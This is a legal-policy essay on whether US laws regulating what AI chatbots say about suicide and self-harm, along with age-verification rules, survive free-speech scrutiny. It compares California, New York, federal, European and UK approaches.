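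A state can sometimes defend a law that affects speech by pointing to a purpose unrelated to content. *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (Thayer, 2026), an article for the America First Policy Institute, cites *TikTok v. Garland*, in which the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app. The Court thought Congress would have passed the law even if its only purpose had been to protect Americans' data. California's protocol clause exists to change what chatbots write about self-harm and has no comparable second purpose.

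Under strict scrutiny, California would next have to show a compelling interest. The Minnesota Supreme Court accepted preserving life as one in *Melchert-Dinkel*, but the state also needs evidence that the speech it restricts contributes to the harm. In 2011, in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the US Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the studies showed at best a correlation with aggression. California has a much stronger case for withholding methods of suicide than it had in *Brown*. But stories of recovery seem to help vulnerable readers a little, which weakens the case for withholding all talk of suicide, so the broad reading would probably fail at this step.

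California would also have to show that no less restrictive law would work as well. The state Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243* analyzes an earlier, less restrictive version of the bill, which focused on what the user says instead of on all content about suicide.

| Text | Self-harm wording | Output affected |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243, earlier version | A protocol for "addressing" suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm "expressed by a user" | Replies to a disclosure |
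| SB 243, as enacted | A protocol for "preventing the production" of self-harm content | Possibly any text about suicide |
| New York's companion law, as FIRE describes it | Protocols to detect and address expressions of self-harm | Replies to a disclosure |
| SB 1119, for children | A protocol against any statement that "promotes" suicide or self-harm | Text in favor of suicide or self-harm |

The earlier version wouldn't affect the teacher and would still get a crisis referral to a user who disclosed suicidal thoughts. But it wouldn't clearly stop a chatbot from giving a method to someone who asked without disclosing such thoughts.

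The word "promotes" makes SB 1119 narrower than SB 243 because it leaves out the prevention lesson, but it is also riskier because it restricts only one side of an argument. A persuasive case for an assisted dying bill might count as promoting suicide, while a persuasive case against it would not. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that favor a viewpoint. The word could also cover as much speech as Minnesota's ban on encouraging suicide, which failed because it wasn't narrow enough. California has more room to restrict what chatbots tell children, so the word is easier to defend in SB 1119 than it would be in a law for adults.

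A narrower rule for adults could avoid both problems. It might require reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from giving users instructions for self-harm, and from urging self-harm on a user who has expressed suicidal thoughts. Such a rule wouldn't affect the novelist or the teacher. A voter could still read the strongest case for assisted dying, because presenting that case to a voter is different from urging a person in crisis to die.

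After *Melchert-Dinkel*, the ban on instructions would be more likely to survive in court than the ban on urging, because the courts in that case and in *Carter* treated encouragement differently.

A court might also uphold SB 243 by reading "self-harm content" narrowly. If it instead struck down the protocol requirement, the duty to tell users that they are talking to an AI could survive, because the statute has a severability clause.

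The outcome could depend on whether a challenge targets the whole provision or only some of its applications. Under *Moody v. NetChoice*, a challenger who wants a whole provision struck down must show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. California could point to the many cases in which the protocol properly stops a chatbot from providing methods or encouragement. A company that runs a writing tool for novelists would have a better case if it challenged only the clause's application to fiction.

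### Is a crisis referral compelled speech?

If chatbot output is speech, a mandatory referral is compelled speech because it adds words to the conversation. The leading cases concern more intrusive orders. Besides Florida's law on newspaper replies, the Supreme Court has rejected a California order that made a utility company put a third party's message in its billing envelopes, and Massachusetts's attempt to make parade organizers include a group whose message they didn't want to convey. In each case, the state had interfered with the speaker's own message.

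A helpline number under a chatbot's reply hardly changes what the reply says, although it looks a little like the insert in the billing envelope. SB 243 lets the company choose the wording of the referral and doesn't require it to repeat the number or end the conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic already provide referrals voluntarily.

Courts apply a milder test to some commercial disclosures. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), as Thayer explains, a state may require a business to give "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. SB 243's AI notice fits this test well because it is factual and companies must give it whenever a reasonable person would otherwise think they were talking to a human. Companies must always give the notice to users they know are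 minors.

The referral fits *Zauderer* less well. A crisis line's number is factual, but the line is someone else's service, and giving the number doesn't correct any deception. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to a California law that made licensed pregnancy clinics post a notice about state-funded services, including abortion. The Court reasoned that the notice didn't concern the clinics' own services and that abortion is "anything but" uncontroversial. A state defending a referral could distinguish the case on the second ground but not the first.

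The referral requirement might survive even a stricter test, because it is hard to think of a less burdensome way to reach someone at the moment they disclose suicidal thoughts. In *NIFLA* the Court suggested that California could advertise its services itself, but an advertising campaign can't be timed to that disclosure. The state would be weakest on evidence, since nobody has shown that repeated referrals lead people to get help. A law requiring one referral would be more likely to survive than one requiring a referral in every reply.

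SB 243 also requires companies to disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. That is closer to an opinion than the undisputed fact that 988 is a crisis line. Thayer warns that courts may be stricter if a state makes a company call parts of its own service "harmful to minors". In November 2025 a federal judge blocked a Colorado law that would have made social media platforms show young users notices about the effects of social media on their health. Scientists still argue about those effects. California requires companies to say only that chatbots "may not be suitable", so its notice is easier to defend than Colorado's but harder to defend than a notice giving the 988 number.

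Thayer considers a duty to publish statistics, such as how often minors type words like "suicide", relatively safe. But in 2024 a federal judge blocked a disclosure requirement in SB 976, California's law on addictive social media feeds. SB 243's annual count of referrals would at least be factual, but easy to misread. A high number could mean that many users were in danger or that the company's classifier was wrong about most of them.

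### Shutting a chatbot off for 24 hours

S 5668's shut-off is also content-based, because what the user writes triggers it. A rule closing every companion chatbot at midnight would not depend on what users write. New York's interest would again be preserving life, but the shut-off would stop conversation on every subject for a day. Someone who mentioned suicidal thoughts on Monday evening couldn't use the chatbot to prepare for a job interview on Tuesday.

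New York would have trouble showing that it needs a measure as severe as a day-long shut-off when its existing law already requires detection and a referral. The shut-off also conflicts with the clinical advice against abandoning someone in a crisis. It could discourage disclosure, since users would soon learn that answering honestly makes them lose access. Because few users are in danger, even a fairly accurate classifier could shut out far more people by mistake than it protected.

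The best argument for a shut-off is that when a chatbot has spent weeks agreeing with a user's despair, another reply may be more dangerous than silence. That supports stopping chatbots that encourage suicide, but not every chatbot whose user mentions it. A bill limited to chatbots that encourage suicide would affect much less speech, and it could require the company to connect the user with a person before the conversation ended. The broader bill, as FIRE describes it, would struggle even under intermediate scrutiny.

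### What the ruling on social media feeds means for chatbots

SB 976 bars social media companies from giving minors a feed based on their personal data unless a parent consents. Meta, TikTok and Google argued that this violated their free speech rights and those of their users. On August 5, Judge Edward Davila of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to block the feed provisions while the case continued (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026).

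The companies said that a personalized feed conveys a message, roughly that the user will find these posts interesting. Davila replied that nobody at the company decides what is interesting. An algorithm predicts what will keep each user engaged, so the feed is a "mirror" of the user's own interests, and a company that shows someone cat videos is not expressing a view about cats.

He treated content rules differently. People write a platform's community standards, which express moral judgments about what belongs there. One of his examples was the judgment that content encouraging self-harm is bad. SB 976 survived partly because it didn't regulate such rules.

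SB 243's protocol does touch the kind of judgment that Davila regarded as expressive. OpenAI makes such a judgment when it decides what ChatGPT may say about suicide, and a state that dictates the rule interferes with it. His reasoning gives more support to laws about a chatbot's memory or its tendency to flatter, because a chatbot that agrees with whatever its user believes reflects that user, as a feed can. But the comparison isn't exact, since a feed arranges videos that other people made, while a chatbot writes the words itself.

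Davila also rejected the argument based on users' right to receive information. SB 976 removed nothing from the platforms, and young users could still search for any video they wanted. SB 243, read broadly, would remove the chatbot's answer. The teacher could look for a prevention lesson elsewhere, but she couldn't get one from the chatbot. Companies challenging that reading could therefore accept Davila's reasoning about users' rights and still argue that their case was different.

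His order is a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, and he noted that further evidence could show the provisions are unconstitutional. An earlier ruling in the same litigation went partly against the state, blocking the disclosure requirement and default settings that would have stopped children from using a platform or receiving notifications at certain hours. A time limit may therefore fail even if it applies to every subject.

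The litigation also suggests that companies may have to bring some challenges themselves. When the trade group NetChoice sued over SB 976, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the group couldn't contest the feed rules as they applied to each of its members, because the members' feeds differed too much. Chatbots' self-harm rules differ at least as much. Individual companies may have their own reasons not to sue, and OpenAI publicly supported SB 1119, though its support doesn't waive the rights of ChatGPT users.

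### Two views of the same laws

FIRE objects that these laws burden both the developers who make expressive choices and the users who write prompts. It focuses mostly on S 5668, which would also fine a company when a "misleading" or "harmful" reply results in demonstrable harm. FIRE argues that this would let the government punish speech it considers false, or even true speech it considers harmful. The objection is strong, because under such a rule an accurate explanation of a bleak diagnosis could expose a company to a fine if the patient reacted badly.

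FIRE is less persuasive about California. It criticizes SB 243 for targeting undefined "rewarding" features, but the enacted text contains no such provision. FIRE also points out that similar laws on social media have led to injunctions, repeals and vetoes, but that record now includes Davila's refusal to block SB 976. And it treats New York's referral law and the shut-off as parts of one trend. A referral lets the conversation continue, so a court could easily uphold the referral law and strike down the shut-off.

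Thayer wants more regulation. He argues that a chatbot answers one user instead of hosting a public debate, and that it is no more a "modern public square" than a child's diary is. He compares chatbots with swimming pools, which owners must fence because they attract children. He would therefore require user accounts, age checks, parental controls and published risk assessments. He expects courts to uphold such rules under intermediate scrutiny or *Zauderer*.

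Thayer's comparison to a diary is awkward for his argument, because most people would be alarmed by a law about what they could write in one, even though a diary isn't a public square. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court gave particular protection to what people read in the privacy of their homes. Thayer also advises legislators to "steer away from content-based restrictions". This advice counts against SB 243's protocol clause, so he and FIRE disagree less about that clause than about regulation in general.

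The Assembly committee's staff defend content rules more directly. They argue that a language model generates text piece by piece without conveying any message that a person chose in advance. Until a higher court rules otherwise, they adopt Sunstein's statement that AI "operating on its own" can be stopped "consistent with the First Amendment". But Sunstein also thinks restricting AI can violate users' rights. The staff acknowledge that children have a right to information, though they doubt courts will extend it to text from a machine designed to keep a child engaged.

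Their other, more modest argument is that SB 1119 mostly covers "abhorrent content" that an adult would probably be liable for saying to a child. That is a reasonable defense of a rule against encouraging a child to self-harm, but not of SB 243's protocol, which also applies to a chatbot's conversations with adults. A human editor can lawfully help the novelist with her chapter, and a colleague can help the teacher write her lesson.

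## Can minors be protected without limiting adults?

Protecting minors without limiting adults is only partly possible. A company that wants to treat minors differently has to find out which users are minors, and any method it uses will either mistake some adults for minors or make adults prove their age. Many legislators accept these burdens on adults. California's newest chatbot law applies its strictest duties only to conversations with children, and a US Senate bill from July 2026 would forbid chatbots to encourage children to harm themselves, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

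Limiting what chatbots may say only to minors makes moral sense, since even Mill excluded children from his harm principle. Such limits are also easier to defend in court because judges readily accept protecting children as a compelling interest, though minors have free speech rights of their own.

### Violent games and fairy tales

The leading case on those rights is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). California had made it illegal to sell or rent violent video games to minors, although parents could still buy the games for them. The state wanted the Supreme Court to treat violent material the way it had treated sexual material since 1968, when it let New York punish shopkeepers for selling minors sexual magazines that adults could lawfully buy.

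The Court refused. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a state may protect children from harm but has no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed." He argued that the United States has no tradition of keeping violent stories from children, and gave *Grimm's Fairy Tales* as an example. California also said it was helping parents. Scalia doubted that a state could punish sellers just in case a child's parents disapproved, and he thought it odd to call the games dangerous and then let any parent overrule the ban.

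The same decision would constrain a state that wanted to keep all talk of suicide from minors. Teenagers read *Romeo and Juliet* at school, and prevention leaflets address them directly. A 16-year-old therefore has a right to receive much of what a chatbot might write about suicide.

### What *Paxton* changed

*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) made age checks easier to defend, but it concerned material that minors have no right to see. The Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that requires a commercial website to verify its visitors' ages if more than a third of its content is sexual material harmful to minors. In 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service, the Court had found a federal law with a similar aim probably unconstitutional because it burdened adults too much.

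Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that a state may keep such material from minors because the First Amendment doesn't protect their access to it, and that this power includes ordinary means of enforcement, such as asking for proof of age. In his view, adults have a right to see the material, but not a right to see it without proving their age. Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Ruling Shifts Ground on Online Age Verification and Free Speech* quotes his conclusion that the law "only incidentally burdens the protected speech of adults", so intermediate scrutiny was enough. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, arguing for strict scrutiny because the law burdened adults based on what they wanted to read, though she thought Texas might pass even that test.

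The first step of Thomas's argument fails for speech about suicide, because minors may lawfully receive most of it. A state could reply that some of this speech is different, such as urging a particular child to die or explaining a method. That may be right, but the state has good reasons to keep such output from adults too, so it wouldn't need an age check. An age check is useful only for speech that adults may receive and minors may not, and after *Brown*, little speech outside sexual material fits that description.

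An age check on a chatbot would also cover far more innocent speech than Texas's law, which applies to sites with a large share of sexual content. Only a tiny share of ChatGPT conversations concern self-harm, yet adults would have to prove their age even to get help with a recipe or a tax return. A state could instead require the check only when a conversation turned to suicide, but then a user who had just disclosed suicidal thoughts would be asked for identification.

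### The Ohio ruling

Some critics expected courts to extend *Paxton* anyway. Masnick and Gellis, who write for the technology blog Techdirt, cite *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026) as evidence that this has happened. The case concerns an Ohio law that requires a parent's consent before a child under 16 can open a social media account. A trial judge blocked the law in 2025, but the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, reversed that decision on June 18, 2026.

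The three judges each reasoned differently. Judge Eric Clay applied strict scrutiny and thought the law passed. Judge Kevin Ritz also applied strict scrutiny but thought it failed. Judge Alice Batchelder voted for Ohio because NetChoice, the trade group that sued, hadn't made the showing that *Moody* requires for a challenge to a whole statute. She doubted that strict scrutiny was appropriate but didn't decide. Because Clay and Ritz both rejected the milder test used in *Paxton*, the decision is weak support for the claim that *Paxton* is spreading. It does show a law surviving that most courts would have blocked a year or two earlier.

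Clay reasoned that California had restricted a kind of story, while Ohio was trying to reduce the effects of unsupervised social media use, whatever the posts were about. He relied on the Surgeon General and researchers who had found a "potentially significant connection" between social media and harms such as depression. In *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, Calvert (2026) objects that *Brown* required a direct causal link and that Clay settled for correlation.

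The objection is a fair criticism of Clay's wording but a less fair one of Ohio's evidence. Batchelder describes a study that used Facebook's gradual arrival at American colleges as a natural experiment. At colleges where the site appeared, depression rose 9% over its earlier level and anxiety rose 12%. But the study covered college students, not children under 16. A state defending a chatbot law would have less evidence, because the most detailed study of real conversations so far covers 19 people whom researchers chose because they had come to harm.

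Ritz's main criticism was practical. Under Ohio's law a parent consents once, and the child can then use the site without supervision. He couldn't see how one signature would prevent lost sleep or depression. Clay answered that involving parents at all reduces the danger, because many don't know which platforms their children use.

The ruling helps a state that wants to require parental consent for chatbot accounts more than one that wants to control what chatbots tell minors about suicide. Clay stressed that Ohio left every idea available. He added that his opinion didn't endorse censoring information about American history or medical services. A chatbot's advice on getting help for suicidal thoughts is much like medical information.

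Another part of the ruling could matter more. Clay and Batchelder agreed that NetChoice couldn't assert the rights of its members' young users, because the companies profit from habits that Ohio considers harmful. The judge in *Garcia* had let Character.AI rely on its users' rights. If other courts follow the Ohio ruling, a chatbot company defending minors' access will lose its best argument, the listener's right to receive information. Minors could sue for themselves, but a teenager is unlikely to go to court for the right to discuss suicidal thoughts in private. Ritz pointed out that minors would face the cost of a lawsuit and might have to give up their anonymity in order to defend it.

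The ruling may not last. MediaPost's *Court Refuses To Reconsider Ohio Parental Consent Law* (2026) reports that the Sixth Circuit refused in August to reconsider it. On August 17, however, the court put its judgment on hold so that NetChoice could ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. NetChoice previewed its petition in October, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026).

Age-check laws elsewhere have also survived without a clear ruling on minors' rights. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce age checks and parental consent on social media while a challenge continued. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Allows Social Media Age Check Law for Now* (2025) reports that Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional but didn't think NetChoice had justified an emergency order. In July 2026 the justices let Texas enforce a law requiring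 parental consent before minors download apps (Law360, *Supreme Court Lets Texas Age Verification Law Stand*). On October 15 another appeals court rejected NetChoice's challenge to a Georgia law much like Ohio's. Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026) quotes the court's explanation that NetChoice hadn't even listed all of its members that the law covers. A company with better evidence about its own product could still win.

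### How a chatbot company decides who is a minor

Age assurance means any way of establishing or estimating a user's age. The simplest is to ask, but a 14-year-old can type a false birth date. Companies can also check an identity document, or estimate age from a photograph of the user's face or from the user's behavior.

OpenAI began predicting the ages of ChatGPT users in January 2026. Its model uses how long an account has existed, when the user is usually active, how their usage changes over time and what age they gave. When the company is unsure of a user's age, it applies the settings for under-18s. An adult misclassified as a minor can restore full access by verifying their age through Persona, an outside company, for instance with a selfie.

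Under the teen settings, ChatGPT limits depictions of self-harm, graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. OpenAI had announced a stricter approach in September 2025, saying it would train ChatGPT not to discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers, even in creative writing. Taken literally, that would have stopped the student's essay on *Romeo and Juliet* and any conversation in which a teenager disclosed suicidal thoughts. OpenAI can hardly have meant to stop those conversations, since under its rules the assistant should not change the subject when a user is in crisis. The company also said it would try to contact the parents of a minor who had suicidal thoughts and, if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities.

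Character.AI went further in November 2025, when it stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its Characters, after cutting their chat time to two hours a day. They could still use the app to make videos and stories. The company combined its own age model with outside checks. Anthropic doesn't allow minors to use Claude and closes accounts it confirms belong to them.

A mistake about age therefore restricts an adult more at one company than at another. A 25-year-old mistaken for a teenager loses access to some kinds of content on ChatGPT, but on Character.AI would have been unable to chat until they proved their age.

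These restrictions also work only if teenagers don't go elsewhere. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have tried to shape state bills so that some of their main products are exempt. A teenager shut out of one chatbot could then move to an exempt one.

### The errors in a hypothetical million users

Suppose a chatbot has a million users, of whom 100,000 are minors, and its age estimator misclassifies 5% of adults as minors and 10% of minors as adults. The chatbot will then mistakenly restrict 45,000 adults, who will make up a third of all the users it restricts, and leave 10,000 minors on the adult settings.

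The company can change how strongly it must suspect that someone is a minor before treating them as one, but any change that leads it to treat fewer minors as adults will also lead it to treat more adults as minors, and vice versa. The rates in this table are invented for illustration.

| Setting | Adults taken for minors | Minors taken for adults | Adults restricted | Minors not restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
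| Lenient | 1% | 30% | 9,000 | 30,000 |
| Middle | 5% | 10% | 45,000 | 10,000 |
| Strict | 15% | 3% | 135,000 | 3,000 |

Moving from the lenient to the middle setting catches 20,000 more minors and restricts 36,000 more adults, or about two adults for each extra minor. Moving from the middle to the strict setting catches only 7,000 more minors and restricts 90,000 more adults, or about 13 for each extra minor. The remaining minors are the hardest to find, probably because a 17-year-old and a 19-year-old use a chatbot in much the same way.

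Most of these people are in no danger. If both groups showed signs of suicidal planning at the weekly rate OpenAI reported for all its users, 0.15%, the move to the strict setting would put about 10 more at-risk minors and 135 at-risk adults under the teen rules each week. If those rules make the chatbot more careful and quicker to involve another person, the 135 adults may benefit too. If the rules make it refuse to talk about suicide, all 145 people lose a conversation they may need.

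A right to appeal reduces the number of adults the company restricts by mistake, but those who appeal give up some privacy. On the middle setting, if two-thirds of the 45,000 adults appealed successfully, 15,000 would remain restricted and 30,000 would have handed over a photograph of their face or an identity document. A law requiring every user to show a document would be more intrusive, since all 900,000 adults would have to do so.

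### The GUARD Act

The most far-reaching federal proposal is the GUARD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors and require all chatbots to verify their users' ages, according to Medill (2026), a news service at Northwestern University. *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from his office, adds that chatbots would have to disclose that they are neither human nor professionals. Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicited them to commit self-harm or violence.

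These terms differ greatly in how much speech they affect. The crime of soliciting a minor to commit self-harm is close to what Massachusetts punished in *Carter*, and it doesn't cover prevention, fiction or the debate about assisted dying. The ban on companions would apply even to a chatbot that had never mentioned self-harm or had encouraged a lonely teenager to call a friend. Its defenders could use Clay's argument that the danger comes from prolonged use rather than from any idea. But Ohio allowed children access with a parent's consent, which a flat ban would not. The age checks would apply to every adult who uses a chatbot for any purpose, well beyond what the Supreme Court approved in *Paxton*.

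The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on April 30, 2026. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* notes that civil liberties and privacy groups call its language too broad. The vote cleared the bill for the full Senate, but by early December 2026 there was no sign of a floor vote. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January.

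PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that the House passed a separate package of child safety bills in June. In August, a Senate committee advanced four competing proposals, some of which cover chatbots, and several senators called the House version "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

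### Anonymity

FIRE's *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* argues that a rule for children can end anonymity for everyone. The Ohio law it discusses mentions only under-16s but in practice requires adults to show that they are older. People who already hide suicidal thoughts for fear of hospitalization may be even less willing to type them into a service that has a copy of their driver's license, even if the company keeps its promise to store the license separately from their chats.

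Stored documents can also leak. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' IDs from a contractor's systems. Some of those users had sent them to appeal a decision about their age.

Predicting age from behavior spares most adults that risk, but it requires the company to analyze how everyone uses the service. Thomas's comparison with showing proof of age in a shop is imperfect because a shopkeeper glances at a card and gives it back, whereas a chatbot company already has a record of the customer's conversations and can link it to a name.

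### Teenagers who can't turn to a parent

Clay cites the American Psychological Association's view that young people are biologically and psychologically more vulnerable than adults to the dangers of social media. The same is probably true of chatbots. A 13-year-old has less experience to draw on when judging a flattering reply and may be less able to see that a crisis will pass. By Feinberg's standard, a child's decision to die is never voluntary enough for others to stand aside.

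This justifies giving minors more protection, but not necessarily by having chatbots talk with them less. A teen setting that avoids the subject would prevent a chatbot from asking directly about suicide. Researchers have tested asking teenagers this directly and did not find that it harmed them.

What a rule expects of parents also matters. Most parents would want to know that their child was in danger, and many could help. But some teenagers are in distress because of violence at home, or because they fear being thrown out if their parents learn they are gay. A chatbot that may alert a parent is one more place where these teenagers can't speak freely. California's new law forbids alerts that could seriously endanger the child.

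Some critics, including Mullin (2026), object to building the rules around parents. Mullin's *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, written for the digital-rights group EFF, makes this argument against another federal bill. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, opposes age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans, but favors parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Parental controls are optional, so they don't force every adult to prove their age. But they do the least for children whose parents are absent, uninterested or dangerous.

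Some forms of parental involvement are riskier for teenagers than others. Parents who are asked to consent to an account learn only that their child uses a chatbot, while those who receive an alert learn that the child may be in danger. Parents with access to the conversations could learn everything the child has written, including about them. A teenager with a violent father might be able to tolerate asking for his consent, but letting him read the conversations could put the teenager in more danger than the chatbot does.

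## How do legal systems outside the United States draw the line?

In the United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia, a chatbot may discuss suicide frankly with an adult as long as it doesn't encourage or assist it. China allows the conversation too, but the company behind a companion chatbot must contact someone if the user's life is clearly in danger, whether or not the user agrees. European courts also judge limits on speech differently from American ones, by asking whether a limit does enough good to justify the speech it prevents.

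### Proportionality

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 countries, including the UK and every member of the EU. It gives everyone freedom of expression, which expressly includes the freedom "to receive and impart information and ideas". American lawyers have to infer a right to receive information from the First Amendment, which doesn't mention one.

A state may restrict expression on three conditions. The restriction must be based on a law clear enough for people to foresee how it will apply. It must serve one of the aims that Article 10 lists, such as protecting health, preventing crime or protecting the rights of others. And it must be "necessary in a democratic society", meaning that it meets a pressing social need and is proportionate to its aim.

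In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights held that Article 10 protects even ideas that offend, shock or disturb. Governments may restrict speech only where "necessary," which the Court read as stricter than "useful" but looser than "indispensable." It still upheld Britain's seizure of a handbook that gave schoolchildren frank advice about sex, because it thought national authorities were better placed to judge what their society needed. The Court calls this latitude the margin of appreciation.

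In the United States, a law that a court classifies as content-based will probably be struck down under strict scrutiny. That classification matters much less under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. A state may restrict speech on a particular subject if its reasons are strong enough, and the more speech it restricts, the stronger those reasons must be. A ban on chatbots giving users methods of suicide, which restricts little speech, would therefore be much easier to defend than a ban on all talk about suicide.

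The closest precedent for the broader ban is *Open Door and Dublin Well Woman v. Ireland* (1992). Irish courts had forbidden two counseling agencies to tell pregnant women how to reach abortion clinics abroad. The European Court accepted that Ireland had a legitimate aim but found the ban disproportionate, because it applied to every woman, whatever her age, health or reasons for asking, and because women could find the same information elsewhere without a trained counselor's help. A user whom a chatbot turns away may likewise end up on a suicide forum.

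*Lings v. Denmark* (2022) concerned a retired doctor who campaigned for assisted dying and had published general guidance on suicide online, which was legal in Denmark. Danish courts convicted him of assisting suicide because he had also helped particular people, in one case only by giving advice. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the conviction because it punished only his help to individuals, not the general information. The Minnesota Supreme Court drew much the same line in *Melchert-Dinkel*. By that standard, a state could punish tailoring a suicide method to one user, but not explaining an assisted dying bill.

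### Does Article 10 cover a chatbot's reply?

The doctor and the counselors were human, but Bassini (2025) argues in *Speech without a Speaker* that Article 10 also covers a language model's output, because of the people who read it. He thinks the search for a speaker is probably hopeless, since a model works out its replies from data and can depart from what its programmers put in. He also cites the legal scholar de Vries, who points out that only the victim of a violation can complain to the European Court; an AI system would struggle to qualify as one.

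A reader can qualify as a victim of a blocking order that wasn't aimed at them. In *Cengiz v. Turkey* (2015), Turkey had blocked all of YouTube to keep people away from ten web pages. The European Court of Human Rights accepted several law professors as victims of the order and ruled in their favor. In an earlier Swedish case about satellite television, the Court had held that the right to receive information can extend to culture and entertainment. That helps someone who wants to talk to a chatbot about their own life rather than politics.

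But *Cengiz* doesn't prove Bassini's point. People had made the videos on YouTube, and the professors complained about their right to impart information as well as to receive it. And Turkey lost because its law didn't authorize the block, so the Court didn't need to weigh the benefits of blocking against the harms. Bassini's better argument is the one Sunstein makes about American law, that when a government censors a machine's answers, it controls what people can read.

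If he is right, states can still restrict chatbots. Bassini distinguishes coverage, which means a state must justify restricting the speech, from protection, which applies only if that justification fails. A state would have to justify a rule against encouraging a suicidal user, but it could do so easily. The Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) starts from the principle that states' commitments under the Convention still apply as technology changes.

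### The United Kingdom

Suicide stopped being a crime in England and Wales in 1961, but encouraging or assisting it can still bring up to 14 years in prison. The offender must do something capable of encouraging or assisting suicide and must intend that result. The crime doesn't require a particular victim or an attempt. A newer offense, with a maximum of five years, covers messages that encourage or assist serious self-harm.

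The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended a broader self-harm offense in 2021, according to Police Oracle's *Those who encourage serious self-harm could be jailed for five years*. Parliament has now passed one, but the government's online copy of *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 136* (2026) still listed it as not in force in August. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records a proposal that ministers consult self-harm charities, clinicians and lawyers and then issue guidance on the offense. Such guidance could reassure people who run support groups, which exist so that people can talk frankly about self-injury.

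The requirement of intent already protects most people who speak or write about suicide. A helpline volunteer who asks about suicidal thoughts doesn't mean to encourage suicide, and neither does a novelist or someone campaigning for assisted dying. But this requirement is as hard to apply to a chatbot in Britain as in the United States.

The Online Safety Act 2023 avoids part of this problem by regulating services. Companies must assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content and take proportionate steps to reduce it. Their duties are stronger for "priority offenses", which have included encouraging suicide from the start. Digital Policy Alert's *Online Safety Act (Priority Offences) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* dates the addition of self-harm to January 8, 2026. Services that children use must also keep children from encountering content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions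 for suicide or self-injury, even if it is legal. In 2022, the government dropped planned duties on content that is legal but harmful to adults, after critics warned that platforms would remove lawful speech.

Whether the UK's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot depends on features that have little to do with suicide. *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), a guide from the UK regulator Ofcom, explains that the Act covers chatbots that let users share content with one another, search several websites or databases, or can produce pornography, but not chatbots that do none of these things. Gordons' *Chatbots and the Online Safety Act* (2024) adds that material from a chatbot falls under the Act when users share it with others. The Act may therefore not cover a chatbot that only replies to its user, although a lonely user is most likely to confide in that kind. Figueiredo's *AI chatbots tackled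 'case by case' under UK online safety law* (2025) reports that an Ofcom official conceded in November 2025 that products such as ChatGPT are a gray area and that the regulator deals with them case by case.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) lets UK ministers extend the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content to any internet service that can generate content with AI. This power took effect when the Act became law in April, but it doesn't itself impose any duty on chatbot companies. Ministers must report on their progress by December 31, 2026, unless they put draft regulations before Parliament first. Companies that broke the extended rules could face fines of up to 10% of their global revenue, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026).

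Stephenson Harwood warns that the power covers only illegal content and crime, and that a chatbot can encourage suicide without breaking the law. Although the country criminalises encouraging suicide, no crime occurs if nobody had the necessary intent. Ministers might be able to solve this, since they can also rewrite the Online Safety Act's provisions on bots and could specify whose intent counts.

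Such broad powers are a free-speech concern in themselves. Tech Policy Press' *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* notes that the proposal let ministers amend any provision of the Act in relation to illegal AI content. The final version protects only the definition of "harm" from amendment. Both houses of Parliament must approve the regulations but by convention cannot amend them. Ministers may extend to chatbots a duty to consider users' freedom of expression, but they can also extend the other duties without it. British judges can't strike down an Act of Parliament that violates Article 10, but they can usually quash ministers' regulations that do.

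In March 2026 the House of Lords voted for a harsher measure that would make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. In June, RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) reported no immediate risk for developers. A criminal penalty for one bad reply would give companies a strong reason to avoid discussing self-harm altogether.

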